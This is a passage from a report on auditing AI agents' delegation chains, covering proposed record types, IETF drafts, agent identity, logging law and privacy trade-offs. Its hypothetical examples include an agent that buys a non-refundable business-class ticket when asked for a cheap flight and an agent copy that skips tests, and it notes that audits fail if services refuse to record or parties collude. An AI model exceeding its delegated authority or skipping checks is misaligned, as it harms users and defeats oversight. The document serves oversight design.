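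These scenarios are hypothetical. A language model generated about 1,700 candidate threats, and an expert reviewed them for plausibility before the researchers organized them into 193 items. They are useful as a checklist, but they don't show how often such failures occur. Nguyen and colleagues also scored 16 security frameworks on how well they covered the threats, using a three-point scale and expecting an average of at least 2. The average was 1.34 for data leakage and 1.23 for problems caused by agents' unpredictability. Because the threats came from the same exercise, low scores may partly reflect how the researchers chose and worded the threats.

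### Making records joinable between organizations

IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* summarizes a workshop whose participants agreed that people still have very limited ability to tell who is acting online and on whose behalf. Most login and logging systems assume that an identifiable person is behind each action.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common design for the missing records. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. To get a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

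The September draft defines four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example in the software team |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a release to the test site only |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and within what limits | The planner lets the rented tester read version 41 until 15:00 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user approves a public release the next day |
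| Action | What happened at the point where the action took effect | The deployment tool copies version 41 to the public site |

All the records for one task share an identifier that agents pass along with their messages. The W3C header already carries a trace identifier, and the draft would add who is acting, on whose behalf, and with what authority. The tool or service writes its own record of each call, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the agent's account. A separate log can issue a receipt for each record, which prevents anyone from later denying that the record existed or showing different auditors different versions of it.

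With these records, an auditor could determine whether the user approved the public release before or after it happened, which the planner's order alone would not show. But Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system for investigations after the event and leave live monitoring out of scope. They acknowledge that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

When delegation crosses company lines, the receiving company has to decide whether to trust permissions issued by another. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft, notes that the two companies will usually have no prior agreement. It proposes that each delegation may only narrow the authority it passes on, and that anyone who receives a request should be able to verify this. Many existing access tokens rely on the issuing company to enforce the rule. Under the proposal, if the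 planner may only use the test site, the deployer could never present a valid permission for the public one. This kind of check can block a request before it is carried out, rather than only leaving a record for later auditors.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy of it. If the software team runs twenty copies of the same tester, an investigator can't tell from the product's name which copy skipped the tests. Knowing which copy made a request also doesn't establish that it had permission.

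These proposals are not yet standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. One objection, quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), was that the work overlapped with that of several existing groups.

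The session took place in November at the organization's meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group. The agenda set aside 30 of the session's 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and proposed charter and did not allow presentations of draft solutions, so the participants were still discussing what problem to solve.

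*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports broader support for the general aim. It includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It also says that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than others and that no single actor can make agents safe and reliable. It sets research priorities, so companies have no obligation to follow it.

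The law already requires some records. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers company accounts, and the European Union's payment services rules, PSD2, as requiring that transactions be authorized and traceable to someone. They point out that an ordinary log might record only that a payment went through, without linking it to the person who approved it.

The EU's AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A company that rents an agent could therefore comply without having access to the agent's transcript. Many agent teams, probably including one that adds a download button to a shop, would not count as high-risk.

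### Privacy and confidentiality

If investigators can link records, others can use the same records to track a person. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request would reveal much more than a list of the airline websites they visited. Linked records could also expose business secrets. The identifiers in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design would reveal roughly how large a task was and which agents had worked on it, so a customer might learn which subcontractors a supplier uses.

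The draft suggests several protections, but each makes an investigation harder:

| Concern | Proposed protection | What an investigator then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private text ends up in a shared log | Put only a hash in the log and keep the text elsewhere | The text, from whoever holds it |
| One identifier links a person's activity across services | Use a different identifier for each service | Someone who can match the identifiers |
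| The delegation record names everyone involved earlier | Replace the names with a code at the company's boundary | The company that can decode it |
| Services can read identifiers they have no use for | Encrypt the identifiers for a chosen auditor | That auditor's cooperation |

None of these hides everything. Even an entry that contains only a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

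An agent can sometimes prove a fact without disclosing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has sufficient funds without revealing the account balance. This works for a question the parties agreed on in advance, but someone investigating an unexpected failure usually doesn't know beforehand which facts will matter.

The protections suit a dispute like the one over the flight, where the user knows which agent to start with and can ask each company in turn to decode its part. They work poorly for monitoring a whole marketplace, because a monitor looking for coordinated behavior has to recognize the same agent in different places before anyone has complained. One compromise would be to let the marketplace recognize agents by codes, but require a separate decision, perhaps by a court or an independent auditor, before anyone links a code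 to a person.
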